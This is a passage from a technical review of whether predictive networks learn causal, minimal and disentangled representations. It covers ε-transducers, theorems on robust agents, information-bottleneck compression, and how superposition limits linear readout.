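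If the loss is divided by the variance of $y$, an encoder can no longer lower it just by making $y$ vary less. The best encoder then has weights of about −0.48 and 0.88, so it still favours the environment in this example. When a code is too small to hold everything, training on prediction keeps whatever is easiest to predict, which may not be what the modeller cares about.

This is harder to call a loss of *causal* information, because the environment is the main cause of the system's behaviour in the example. Liu calculates that the best single number for predicting the system's next value is almost purely the environment (86.8° from the system axis), with an error of 0.050, compared with 0.174 for the system's own current value. An encoder that recorded the main cause of $s$ would score close to zero on causal fidelity, because the measure depends on which variable is labelled "system".

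The gap also disappears if the code can hold two numbers. Different pairs of $s$ and $e$ lead to different forecasts of the next pair, so a minimal sufficient representation of this world has to distinguish them all. Liu's encoders are too small to be sufficient, whereas premise 1 of the three-premise argument concerns codes that are just large enough.

The neural network results add less than one would expect from their number. Their average fidelity of 0.49 means that the typical encoder was about equally sensitive to both variables. Liu also reports that the networks' loss was 99.3 per cent lower than that of the best linear encoder. But the linear encoders had weights of fixed length, and Liu describes no such limit on the size of the networks' output. Without a limit, a network could cut its loss by 99 per cent by dividing its output by ten, without forecasting any better. The three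 worlds Liu lists with the highest fidelity also break the experiment's stated rule for including worlds.

Liu's most extreme result comes from worlds with 10, 50 or 100 environment variables, where the best linear encoder reportedly ignores the system altogether, with a fidelity of about $10^{-8}$. This can't be right for every world in that test. Any encoder that ignores the system has a loss of at least 0.10, the variance of the environment's fresh noise. In the worlds with the weakest coupling, the total variance of $s$ is at most about 0.055, so an encoder that read only $s$ would do better. For those worlds, either Liu's search missed the minimum or the published settings aren't the ones it ran on.

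The last experiment used recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a hidden state forward, to predict an oscillator (the system) driven by a slowly varying environment. Liu classed a network as environment-dominant if the highest correlation between any hidden unit and the environment exceeded the highest correlation between any hidden unit and the system. This was true of 28 of the 51 networks trained to predict both variables (55 per cent) and 12 of the 49 trained to predict only the system (24 per cent). But the two correlations were almost equal in most networks, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.05. When Liu required a ratio above 1.05, only one network in the first group qualified and none in the second.

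Liu acknowledges that this signal is weak and puts more trust in a test on a changed environment, with three times the damping and twice the noise. The median error rose by a factor of 1.82 for networks that predicted both variables and stayed the same for those that predicted only the system. But perfect predictors would show almost the same contrast. When the target includes the environment, the unpredictable noise grows by a factor of 1.92, in proportion to the increase from $0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.13$ to $0.3^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.25$. It doesn't grow when the target is the system alone. The test made the task harder only for the networks that predicted both variables, so it provides little evidence about what either group represented.

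*CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) shares Liu's general suspicion. It claims that the internal variables of predictive models are often entangled and only weakly aligned with causal factors. The paper uses this claim to motivate adding a module that imposes a causal graph on those variables, but doesn't try to prove the claim.

### Modelling the response to an input

One reply to the barometer problem is to change what the model predicts. Barnett and Crutchfield extend computational mechanics to systems that receive inputs $x$ and produce outputs $y$. Two joint pasts are equivalent when they give the same forecast of future outputs for every sequence of future inputs:

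$$p \sim p' \iff \Pr(\text{future } y \mid \text{future } x,\, p) = \Pr(\text{future } y \mid \text{future } x,\, p').$$

The resulting states and transitions form an ε-transducer. It is the unique minimal predictor of the system's response, just as an ε-machine is for a process without inputs.

A transducer can treat the needle as the input and the weather as the output. If an experimenter sets the needle each morning by tossing a coin, the chance of a storm after "low" is 0.8 if readings cause storms and 0.45 if pressure does, so the two models now have different transducers. If someone instead estimates a transducer from the original record, where the pressure moved the needle, the chance is 0.8 under both models. The mathematics is the same for the experiment and the record, and the results differ only because the inputs were chosen differently.

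Barnett and Crutchfield use the term "causal channel" to mean only that outputs don't depend on future inputs. When a record has no designated input, they suggest building a transducer for every way of dividing the variables into inputs and outputs, then choosing one by parsimony or prior knowledge. The modeller therefore supplies the direction of influence.

The inputs must also vary enough to distinguish one channel from another. The Odd NOT channel, for example, keeps track of whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd. It copies the next input symbol if the count is even and flips it if the count is odd. Given the even process as input, it produces a sequence that never has two 1s in a row. Infinitely many other channels would produce the same output process from that input, including one that ignores its input. Recording which output goes with each input would rule out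 that channel, but not all the others. The even process never contains an odd number of 1s between two 0s, so no record made with it can show how the channel would respond to such a run.

Recent work applies these models to AI agents, with the agent's actions as inputs and its observations as outputs. *AI in a vat*, by Rosas and colleagues, reduces all world models based only on the past to a single machine, an ε-transducer. *From monoliths to modules* (2025) studies how to split large transducers into smaller ones. If nothing hidden influences both the actions and the observations, an ε-transducer is a minimal account of how the agent's actions affect its observations. It covers only those effects and needn't reveal how unobserved parts of the world affect one another.

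### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must know to act well after the world has changed. Suppose a householder earns 1 point for closing the shutters before a storm or leaving them open on a calm day, and 0 otherwise. The best policy is to close them whenever the chance of a storm exceeds 0.5. The householder then learns that the barometer's needle is stuck at "low". A householder who knows that pressure causes storms will leave the shutters open, since the chance of a storm is 0.45, but one who thinks readings cause storms will close them.

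Further changes reveal the probability itself. Keep the needle stuck, and suppose that some outside force also produces a storm with probability $p$, whatever the weather would have been. The first householder should start closing the shutters when

$$p + (1-p) \times 0.45 = 0.5,$$

which is at $p = 1/11$. An observer who saw the switch at that point could work backwards to 0.45. Richens and Everitt base their proof on the same idea, looking for the mixtures of changes at which the best decision flips and calculating the world's probabilities from them.

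The setting is a causal Bayesian network, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, with a probability table for each variable. The changes are local interventions, which alter a variable's value by a rule that doesn't depend on other variables, such as fixing it at a constant, shifting it by a set amount or reversing a yes-or-no answer. If an agent chooses optimally under every mixture of such changes, its choices are enough to work out the graph and the probabilities for every variable that directly or indirectly affects its payoff. The exceptions require finely tuned numbers, as when a variable affects the spread of the payoff but not its average.

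An imperfect agent determines an approximate causal model. An agent's regret is how far its average payoff falls below the best possible one. When regret is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, explains the intuition by induction. To control its payoff under disturbances, an agent has to know how the payoff's direct causes affect it, then how *their* causes affect them, and so on.

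The theorem is consistent with the barometer example because it assumes an ability that the barometer record alone can't provide. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model, and so can't adapt in the required way, if its training data don't determine the model. They contrast their theorem with the earlier causal hierarchy theorem, under which observations alone almost never settle every question about interventions. Even incomplete data from changed conditions can help. If a change to $Y$ alters how often each value of $X$ occurs, then $Y$ influences $X$, and a learner could discover this from unlabelled examples of $X$ alone.

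The theorem requires an agent that can cope with changes to every variable upstream of its payoff, including changes nobody could make, such as producing a storm on demand. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would reveal part of the causal model. They also assume that the agent's decisions don't affect the environment, which is true of a classifier but not of a robot. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions do affect the environment.

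Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace robustness to change with competence at long tasks. Their agent sees the full state of its environment and pursues goals made of up to $n$ steps, succeeding at least $1 - \delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. They show how to estimate, from its choices between pairs of incompatible goals, the probability $P$ that an action in one state leads to another. The error is at most

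$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this is about 0.11 when $n = 51$ and 0.03 when $n = 501$. These probabilities describe the effects of the agent's actions, and since the agent sees the whole state, no hidden variable such as pressure can mislead it. The same work proves that no useful bound exists for an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes, even if it chooses optimally, because we can learn from its choices only which action is most likely to succeed, not how likely.

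That last result doesn't carry over directly to a language model, which is trained on immediate outcomes but outputs odds. The barometer problem does carry over, because a model that has seen only the weather record can give the right odds for every next symbol and still have no basis for choosing between 0.8 and 0.45. Text is a richer record because it includes descriptions of experiments and of people acting on the world, but how far these descriptions narrow the answer depends on what they cover.

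All of these theorems recover a causal model from an agent's choices, whatever the agent's architecture. None requires the agent to have an internal variable for pressure, and a vast table listing the right action for every change would satisfy them. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) therefore proposes studying an agent's memory instead of its policy, to find which differences between histories a capable agent has to preserve. Even a full answer would not show whether separate causes occupy separate parts of the memory.

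## Whether a smaller code has separate parts

A memory can preserve every difference that matters for predicting the future and still mix the factors behind those differences. If pressure toward small codes made networks mix factors or separate them, the effect should appear in the information bottleneck, the standard mathematical description of that pressure.

### The price of a stored bit

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, start from the example of speech. A transcript takes far fewer bits than a recording and keeps all the words, but it loses the speaker's voice. Whether that loss matters depends on the purpose, so they let a second variable define what is relevant. Given data $X$ and a target $Y$, they look for the code $T$ that minimises

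$$I(T;X) - \beta\, I(T;Y).$$

The first term is the number of bits the code keeps about the data $X$, and the second contains the number of bits it provides about the target $Y$. The number $\beta$ sets the weight given to prediction, so storing an extra bit improves the objective if it adds more than $1/\beta$ bits about $Y$. At $\beta = 0$ prediction has no weight, and the best code maps everything to a single point. For a predictor of sequences, $X$ is the past and $Y$ is the future.

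The code may be partly random, so that the same $x$ sometimes gets one codeword $t$ and sometimes another. Tishby and colleagues prove that the best code satisfies

$$p(t \mid x) = \frac{p(t)}{Z(x,\beta)} \exp\!\big(-\beta\, D[\,p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid t)\,]\big),$$

where $D$ is the extra prediction loss from using the codeword's forecast in place of the correct one, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take the two equally common contexts from the first section, which need forecasts of 90/10 and 10/90. Below a $\beta$ of about 1.56, the best code treats them alike. At $\beta = 2$ it distinguishes them but confuses one with the other about 5 per cent of the time, and at $\beta = 10$ it does so about once in 40 million uses.

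The formula depends on $x$ only through its forecast $p(y \mid x)$, so two pasts with the same forecast are encoded the same way at every $\beta$. As $\beta$ grows, pasts with different forecasts stop sharing codewords, provided there are enough codewords. In the limit, the code groups two pasts together exactly when their forecasts agree. This grouping is the minimal sufficient statistic. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, write the same limit as the constrained problem of minimizing $I(S;X)$ over all summaries $S$ with $I(S;Y) = I(X;Y)$.

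Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, identify this limit with the causal states. They warn, however, that the algorithm Tishby and colleagues use to find the code may not work in that limit. They also prefer causal states for describing how a natural process is organised, because the bottleneck usually discards some predictive information and $\beta$ is arbitrary.

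### What a near-perfect predictor costs

For sources like Mess3 the lossless limit needs infinitely many states, so any real predictor has to accept some loss. Marzen and Crutchfield (2017), in *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions*, calculate how fast the cost rises as the loss $d$ falls, where $d$ is the information about the future that the code misses. They divide the space of beliefs into a grid, as Jurgens and Crutchfield do, and store only which cell the current belief is in. Beliefs in the same cell give similar forecasts, so $d$ shrinks at least in proportion to the cell width. The number of occupied cells then grows no faster than

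$$N \sim \left(\frac{1}{d}\right)^{D},$$

where $D$ is the fractal dimension of the set of beliefs. One of their sources with three hidden states has $D \approx 1.8$. For that source, halving the missing information multiplies the number of cells by at most about 3.5 and adds at most 1.8 bits of storage.

The amount of data also limits how many states a learner can justify. Estimates of $d$ from $n$ observations have an error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so finer distinctions than that are pointless. At $D = 1.8$, the bound on the number of states rises as $n^{0.9}$, almost in proportion to the data. For the quiet-ready source, whose causal states form a simple list, Marzen and Crutchfield expected growth of only $\log n$ and confirmed it in simulations.

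These are upper bounds, and a better-designed code might improve on them. They hold wherever the cell boundaries fall, so shifting the grid by half a cell groups the pasts differently but keeps the same bounds.

### The dispute over compression in training

Premise 1 of the three-premise argument is that training pushes networks toward such a code. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that it does. They trained small networks of up to seven layers to sort 4,096 patterns of twelve binary inputs into two classes. To measure information, they divided each neuron's output range into 30 bins and recorded which bin the output fell in. The layers gained information about the label in a short first phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer second phase. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the loss to random noise in the training updates and thought it largely explained why deep networks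 don't overfit.

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reproduced the result and then changed the activation function, which each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. The original networks used tanh, which maps every number to between −1 and 1. The second phase disappeared with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

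The difference can be seen in a single neuron. Suppose it multiplies its input by a weight $w$ and applies tanh. As $w$ grows from zero, the outputs spread over more bins and the measured information rises. When $w$ is large, almost every output is close to −1 or 1 and falls into one of two bins, so the measured information drops toward 1 bit. But tanh is invertible, so the exact output still determines the input. The information is lost in the binning, which is part of the measurement, not the network. With ReLU, the positive outputs keep spreading as $w$ grows, so the measured information keeps rising.

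Saxe and colleagues also found the same compression when they removed the noise from the training updates, and found networks that generalised well without compressing. But one of their experiments supports a weaker version of premise 1. When part of the input was irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers lost information about that part during training, even while their information about the whole input rose.

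Later studies disagreed in the same way. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, adjusted the measurement to each network's activity and found compression without tanh-like saturation, though the amount varied greatly between random starts. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) computed the information exactly, instead of estimating it, in networks whose activations take a limited set of values. It found that tanh networks compressed only in the last hidden layer and that ReLU networks didn't compress in any hidden layer. According to the literature review in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a 2023 analysis of VGG16, a much larger image classifier, found both phases.

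Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, tested five activation functions and again found ordinary compression only with tanh. When they replaced the quantity on the horizontal axis with one based on synergy, the information that several inputs provide only in combination, all five functions showed a compression phase. The new curve may describe training usefully, but it doesn't show that ReLU networks lose information about their inputs.

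Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, give the clearest evidence that compression can be real. The neurons in their networks output only 0 or 1, so the information in a layer is finite and can be measured without artificial bins. With 10,000 test images, the estimate is still reliable only for layers of up to about ten neurons, so they kept to that range. They trained 375 networks on four datasets. All their experiments showed some compression, and in a large majority the information ended at least 25 per cent below its peak. In one network trained on handwritten digits, the layer's activity had nearly collapsed to ten patterns, one for each digit. However, more compressed networks didn't consistently generalise better.

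A theorem rules out exact compression in transformers. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that a transformer with randomly chosen starting parameters gives every prompt a different final vector with probability 1, and that ordinary training preserves this. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same vector. In the coin-tossing example, the sequences AAB and ABA need the same forecast, so a minimal sufficient statistic merges them, but a transformer almost certainly gives them different vectors.

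*Learning is Forgetting* found that a 7-billion-parameter model moved toward the bottleneck's limit, and that a 32-billion-parameter model followed the same course. A model could do this while keeping all prompts distinct, because the paper measures something coarser. Its method scales every activation vector to the same length and records roughly which of a set of random directions the vector is closest to. It describes the input mostly by its current token, and at most by the last four. If a model packed many distinct prompts close together, this measure would register the packing. Across 47 models, those closer to the limit scored better on benchmarks (a correlation of 0.52), although the "limit" is a simplified line that lies above the true one.

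Premise 1 is therefore false of transformers if "minimal" means that pasts with the same forecast share one representation. It may be true at a limited resolution, but that depends on the resolution chosen, the activation function and the amount of regularisation (penalties on large weights). Chelombiev and colleagues found that regularisation increases compression.

### Two bits, two codes

Suppose premise 1 were true without qualification, and a network kept exactly the bits it needed. In the example with the pair of even processes, two codes were equally small, but only one of them mixed the processes. The simplest case has two independent fair bits. Let $a$ record whether a text is in French or English and $b$ whether it is formal or informal, and suppose both affect what comes next. One network stores $(a, b)$. Another stores $(a, a \oplus b)$, where $\oplus$ (exclusive or, XOR) gives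 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they agree.

Each code holds 2 bits about the past. Each can be computed from the other, so they provide the same information about any future. The bottleneck objective therefore has the same value for both at every $\beta$. More generally, no invertible recoding changes mutual information. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby treat this invariance as a reason to study whole layers, and they conclude that interpreting a single neuron is "practically meaningless".

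The same intervention has different effects on the two codes. Both networks store an informal English text, $a = 0$ and $b = 0$, as $(0, 0)$. Changing the first coordinate to 1 gives $(1, 0)$. In the first network, this means French and informal. In the second, it means $a = 1$ and $a \oplus b = 0$, so $b$ must be 1 and the text is now French and formal. A researcher who knows the second code can still control each factor separately, by flipping the second coordinate to change only formality or both coordinates to change only language. But one who assumes that each coordinate is a factor will misinterpret the result.

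Measuring how much each coordinate alone reveals about formality would distinguish the two codes. In the first code, the second coordinate provides 1 bit about formality. In the second code, neither coordinate alone provides any, although together they determine it. But a researcher would have to think of testing for formality first. A researcher who had no labels and checked only whether the coordinates were independent of each other would find two independent fair bits in both networks.

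### What could break the tie

Locatello and colleagues proved a version of this point for continuous factors in 2019. For any set of independent factors, there are infinitely many one-to-one recodings that mix every factor into every coordinate and leave the statistics of the coordinates unchanged. For example, if two independent, normally distributed quantities have equal variance, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two more. A method that uses only unlabelled data can't distinguish the original factors from the mixtures without further assumptions. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models designed to find separate factors. The random seed and the settings often mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels.

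Achille and Soatto argued in 2018 that minimality promotes disentanglement. They call a representation disentangled when its coordinates are statistically independent, and measure how far they depart from independence by total correlation, the sum of the coordinates' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. They showed that limiting the information stored in a network's weights also limits both the total correlation of its activations and the information the activations keep about the input.

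Total correlation is zero for both codes when the data are two fair bits, so it can't help choose between them, though it can with other data. The table shows how many bits each code takes when each coordinate is stored separately.

| Data | $(a, b)$ | $(a, a \oplus b)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, both fair | 2 | 2 |
| Independent, $a = 1$ in 30% of texts and $b = 1$ in 10% | 1.35 | 1.81 |
| Both fair, but $b$ equals $a$ in 90% of texts | 2 | 1.47 |

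In the second row, the mixed coordinate is closer to a fair coin than $b$ is, so it takes more bits to store. The code with separate factors is therefore smaller, as Achille and Soatto's argument would suggest, but only if each coordinate's bits are counted separately. The whole code has an entropy of 1.35 bits in either form. The theorem of Locatello and colleagues concerns continuous factors, so it doesn't apply to these bits. The four combinations of $a$ and $b$ all have different probabilities, so any recoding that shuffles them changes the statistics.

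In the third row, the smaller code stores the language and whether the formality is exceptional for that language. Flipping its first coordinate changes both factors. If language influences formality, that may be what we want, because the second coordinate then records what the language doesn't explain. But a code that stores $b$ and $a \oplus b$ is just as small, so the reduction in size doesn't show which factor influences the other. Independent coordinates match the factors a researcher has in mind only when those factors are independent in the data.

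Noise can also make one code better than the other. Suppose each stored bit has a 5 per cent chance of flipping before a later layer reads it. From $(a, b)$, that layer gets $b$ wrong 5 per cent of the time. From $(a, a \oplus b)$, it has to combine two unreliable bits to get $b$, and the error rate rises to 9.5 per cent. Separate storage therefore gives lower loss if many predictions depend on $b$ alone, but the mixed code does better if many depend on whether $a$ and $b$ agree. The best code depends on what the network has to predict and where the noise enters. Saxe and colleagues warn that the noise that researchers add to measure information is often absent from the network itself.

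### Shorter descriptions and human understanding

Description length, unlike mutual information, depends on the format of the code. Suppose one later component of the network uses $a$ and another uses $b$. If the code is $(a, b)$, each component reads one coordinate. If the code is $(a, a \oplus b)$, the second component has to read both coordinates and compute an XOR, so the network takes longer to describe. But if the input supplied $a$ and $a \oplus b$, the network using $(a, b)$ would need an XOR at the input, and its advantage would disappear. Description length also depends on the descriptive language. Switching languages changes a Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, which is negligible relative to a very long description but can easily exceed the length of the description of one XOR.

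Gauderis and colleagues want to use this sensitivity by treating a network's behaviour as fixed and looking for a shorter description of its parts and wiring. In their example, a network classifies animals and their colours. Its original wiring looks tangled, but a shorter equivalent has one mechanism for the animal and another for the colour. They also cite a result from approximation theory that any efficiently computable function can be broken into a manageable number of pieces, each depending on only a few variables. This makes it plausible that a compact decomposition exists, but gives no reason to think people would understand the pieces.

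They rely for that on the conjecture from the first section, that people can understand most of such a system's important behaviour. They take this "weak principle of explanatory optimism" from Ayonrinde and Jaburi. It rests on the intuition that a model does well by exploiting regularities, and that people have concepts for many of them.

Gauderis and colleagues build this optimism into their measure of length by giving shorter codes to representations they expect people to find easier, such as sparse or low-dimensional ones. They prove that if the ranking by code length agrees with the ranking by ease of interpretation, any compression also improves the explanation, which is close to true by definition. They acknowledge that their proofs don't require the conjecture to be correct, and that if it fails for some network, the search will find no successful compression. It is unclear whether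 anyone can write down such a ranking before knowing what the network's parts mean. Researchers who use description length to choose a dictionary for a sparse autoencoder face a similar problem.

Tan, Liu and Lin (2026) tie interpretability more directly to minimality. In *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, they argue that networks are hard to interpret largely because their excess parameters hide the structure needed for prediction. Their method, DeepIn, multiplies the input variables $X$ by a matrix $B$ and feeds the result to a network $g$, so the prediction is $g(BX)$. Each row of $B$ defines one learned quantity, and each column contains the weights on one input variable. Penalties during training push whole rows and columns to zero, which removes unnecessary quantities and irrelevant variables. A third penalty shrinks $g$. Tan and colleagues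 report prediction errors 30 per cent lower than those of competing methods on a medical dataset and about 20 per cent lower on a dataset of blog posts.

They also prove that, under certain conditions and with enough data, DeepIn finds the right number of learned quantities, relevant variables and network weights. Knowing the number of quantities doesn't determine which ones they are. Suppose two input variables matter and $B$ passes each through unchanged. Rotating the two rows of $B$ by 45 degrees mixes the variables, but $g$ can undo the rotation, so the predictions stay the same. The row and column lengths also stay the same, so the penalties on $B$ don't distinguish the two versions. Only the penalty on $g$ can, because a network that receives each variable separately may need less total weight. The pressure toward separate parts then comes from the preference for sparse wiring, not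 from minimizing the number of dimensions.

One objection to both proposals is that no short, readable version of a capable network exists. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this case. A large model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph. The article argues that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model itself could probably have been far smaller. Much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule covers. The article cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's remark that if simple rules could recognise a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved long ago. A summary that keeps only the main patterns loses these unusual cases, which often carry the risks.

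This is a good reason to doubt that compression will make a whole network readable. It also counts against the canonical view, since even the smallest network with a given ability may be too large for anyone to understand. But the article also mentions that removing entire layers often leaves most of a model's behaviour intact, which suggests that today's networks contain a good deal of redundancy as well as necessary detail.

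The length of a description doesn't determine whether it has separate parts. A telephone directory can't be compressed into a paragraph, but a reader can look up one entry, or correct it, without affecting the others. By contrast, one sentence can completely describe a lamp that is on whenever an odd number of a thousand switches are up, but whether flipping a given switch turns the lamp on or off depends on all the other 999.

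## Superposition, or more features than dimensions

The codes compared so far had a coordinate for every factor. A layer too narrow for this must drop some factors or let them share dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argued that networks often let factors share dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. They offered it as an explanation of polysemanticity, the tendency of single neurons to respond to several unrelated properties.

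### Overlap and recovery

Suppose a layer has $m$ dimensions and its input has $d$ features with values $f_1, \dots, f_d$, most of them zero. In the standard model each feature has a direction $w_i$, and the layer's activations are the sum

$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d = Wf.$$

At most $m$ directions can all be at right angles to one another, so if $d$ is larger than $m$, some must overlap. The simplest way to read feature $i$ is to take the inner product of $h$ with $w_i$. If all the directions have length 1, this gives

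$$\langle w_i, h \rangle = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j \langle w_i, w_j \rangle.$$

The sum on the right is interference, the contribution of other active features to the reading.

Overlap alone is a weak criterion, because anyone can assign a thousand directions to a two-dimensional layer without being able to read anything useful from them. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore count a set of features as in superposition only if each feature's direction overlaps with another's and a single decoder can recover all the features to a stated accuracy. A decoder is any rule that estimates the feature values from $h$, and its accuracy is $R^2$, the share of a feature's variance that it explains. Some features can be read by a non-linear decoder but not by a linear one, which *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls non-linear superposition.

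Polysemanticity can occur without superposition. If two features in two dimensions each have their own neuron, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back recovers both features exactly.

The residual stream has no activation function acting on individual coordinates, so there is no reason to expect features to line up with its axes. Layers that apply an activation function to each neuron favour the axes, but polysemanticity there has causes besides a shortage of neurons. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Random starting weights can still put several features on the same neuron, and regularisation can keep them there.

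### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues trained a small autoencoder, a network that must reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow layer:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

The loss is the squared error on each feature, weighted by its importance. In Elhage and colleagues' main illustration, the network has two dimensions for five features of varying importance. When the features are usually active, the network gives the two most important ones directions at right angles and drops the other three. When each feature is zero 80 per cent of the time, it stores four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues conjectured that real networks noisily simulate larger, sparser ones in which each feature would have its own neuron, though they thought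 it very unclear how far the toy results generalise.

Shi and colleagues work through a case small enough to solve exactly. Two independent features each equal 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the network stores them in one dimension as $h = f_1 - f_2$. When $h$ is 1, only the first feature is active; when it is $-1$, only the second is; and when it is 0, either neither or both are.

The best linear estimate of $f_1$ is $p + h/2$. When $p$ is small, this gives about one half if the first feature is active alone and about minus one half if the second is. It explains half of the variance at every $p$:

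$$R^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(f_1, h)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(f_1)\operatorname{Var}(h)} = \frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p) \times 2p(1-p)} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

A ReLU does much better. $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ equals $f_1$ except when both features are active, which happens with probability $p^2$. Its average squared error is therefore $p^2$, and

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is 0.89 for $p = 0.1$ and 0.99 for $p = 0.01$. A researcher who trained only a linear probe on this layer would think the network had half lost both features.

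Sharing the dimension gives a total error of $2p^2$. Storing only the first feature and guessing 0 for the second gives an error of $p$, so sharing is better whenever $p$ is below one half. If the guess is the second feature's average instead, sharing is better whenever $p$ is below one third.

*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves that the gain from superposition depends on both sparsity and a non-linear readout. With a linear readout, or with directions that don't overlap, $m$ dimensions can reduce the loss by at most an amount proportional to $pm$. With a cubic activation function and features rarer than about one in $m^3$, overlapping directions can reduce it by an amount proportional to $pm^3$. Ten dimensions can then reduce the loss as much as roughly a thousand could without overlap, up to a constant factor.

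### How wide the layer has to be

Real inputs activate many features at once, and the interference between these features adds up. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calculates how many dimensions a layer needs if at most $k$ of its $d$ features are active at a time.

They first consider a single linear map that must read every feature to within an error $\varepsilon$, whichever $k$ features are active. In the worst case, all the interference has the same sign. Keeping every overlap below $\varepsilon/k$ is enough to prevent trouble, and $d$ directions can meet that condition in a number of dimensions proportional to $(k/\varepsilon)^2 \log d$. Garg and colleagues prove that no cleverer design does much better. For a fixed error, the width must grow at least in proportion to

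$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{d}{k},$$

even if the direction used to read a feature differs from the direction used to store it.

Sparse optimisation needs far fewer dimensions. This decoder finds the set of feature values that would produce the observed $h$ with the smallest sum of absolute values. Classical results in compressed sensing, the study of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, guarantee exact recovery with a width proportional to $k \log(d/k)$, and random directions are good enough for this. The formula resembles the number of bits needed to specify which $k$ of the $d$ features are active, about 340 bits for 20 out of a million.

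Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and an activation function to each linear probe hardly reduces the worst-case width. This doesn't contradict the ReLU's success in the two-feature example, where the features were rarely active together, because the worst case concerns inputs on which many features interfere at once.

Such inputs may be unusual. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) assumes random directions and a set of active features chosen independently of those directions. The interference then has mixed signs and partly cancels, so it grows like $\sqrt{k}$ instead of $k$, and a linear readout needs a width proportional only to $k \log d$. With 3,100 dimensions, for example, a typical overlap is about 0.018. Twenty overlaps of that size add up to 0.36 if their signs agree, but typically to about 0.08 if their signs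 are random.

The table compares the decoders for a million features, with 20 active and a tolerated error of one half. The figures for linear maps come from standard bounds for random directions.

| Decoder | Inputs on which it must work | Width grows as | Sufficient width in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | Every combination of $k$ features | $k^2 \log d$ | about 88,000 |
| One linear map | A given combination, with 99% probability | $k \log d$ | about 3,100 |
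| Sparse optimisation | Every combination of $k$ features | $k \log(d/k)$ | about 220 times a constant |

A linear probe may therefore work on ordinary text but fail on an unusual combination of topics, even though the network has stored all the relevant features.

No linear readout can remove interference altogether. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, derive a minimum for its average square,

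$$\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)},$$

or about $1/m$ when there are many more features than dimensions. Exact feature values are then out of reach for a linear readout, but a threshold can still identify exactly which features are active if few enough are.

Borobia and colleagues show that random directions come within 0.05 per cent of this minimum, so a network's closeness to it is little evidence that training has packed its features efficiently. In 40 published weight matrices, mostly dictionaries from sparse autoencoders, they found 0.6 to 20 per cent more interference than the minimum. Autoencoders trained on randomly initialised copies of the same model came within 0.7 per cent of the minimum, so the excess seems to reflect something the model had learned. One possible reason is that some overlap is useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* shows that when features tend to occur together,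 interference between them can help to reconstruct both. Overlap may also encode how similar two forecasts are.

### Why computing costs more than storing

Later layers have to compute new features from the stored ones, such as whether two properties are both present. Shi and colleagues review a proof by Adler and Shavit (2024) that computing these features takes much more room than storing them. If only a few features are active at a time, a layer can store $d'$ yes-or-no features in a number of dimensions proportional to $\log d'$. The proof concerns an architecture that, given suitable weights, can take any ordered list of $d'$ pairs of features and compute whether both features in each pair are present.

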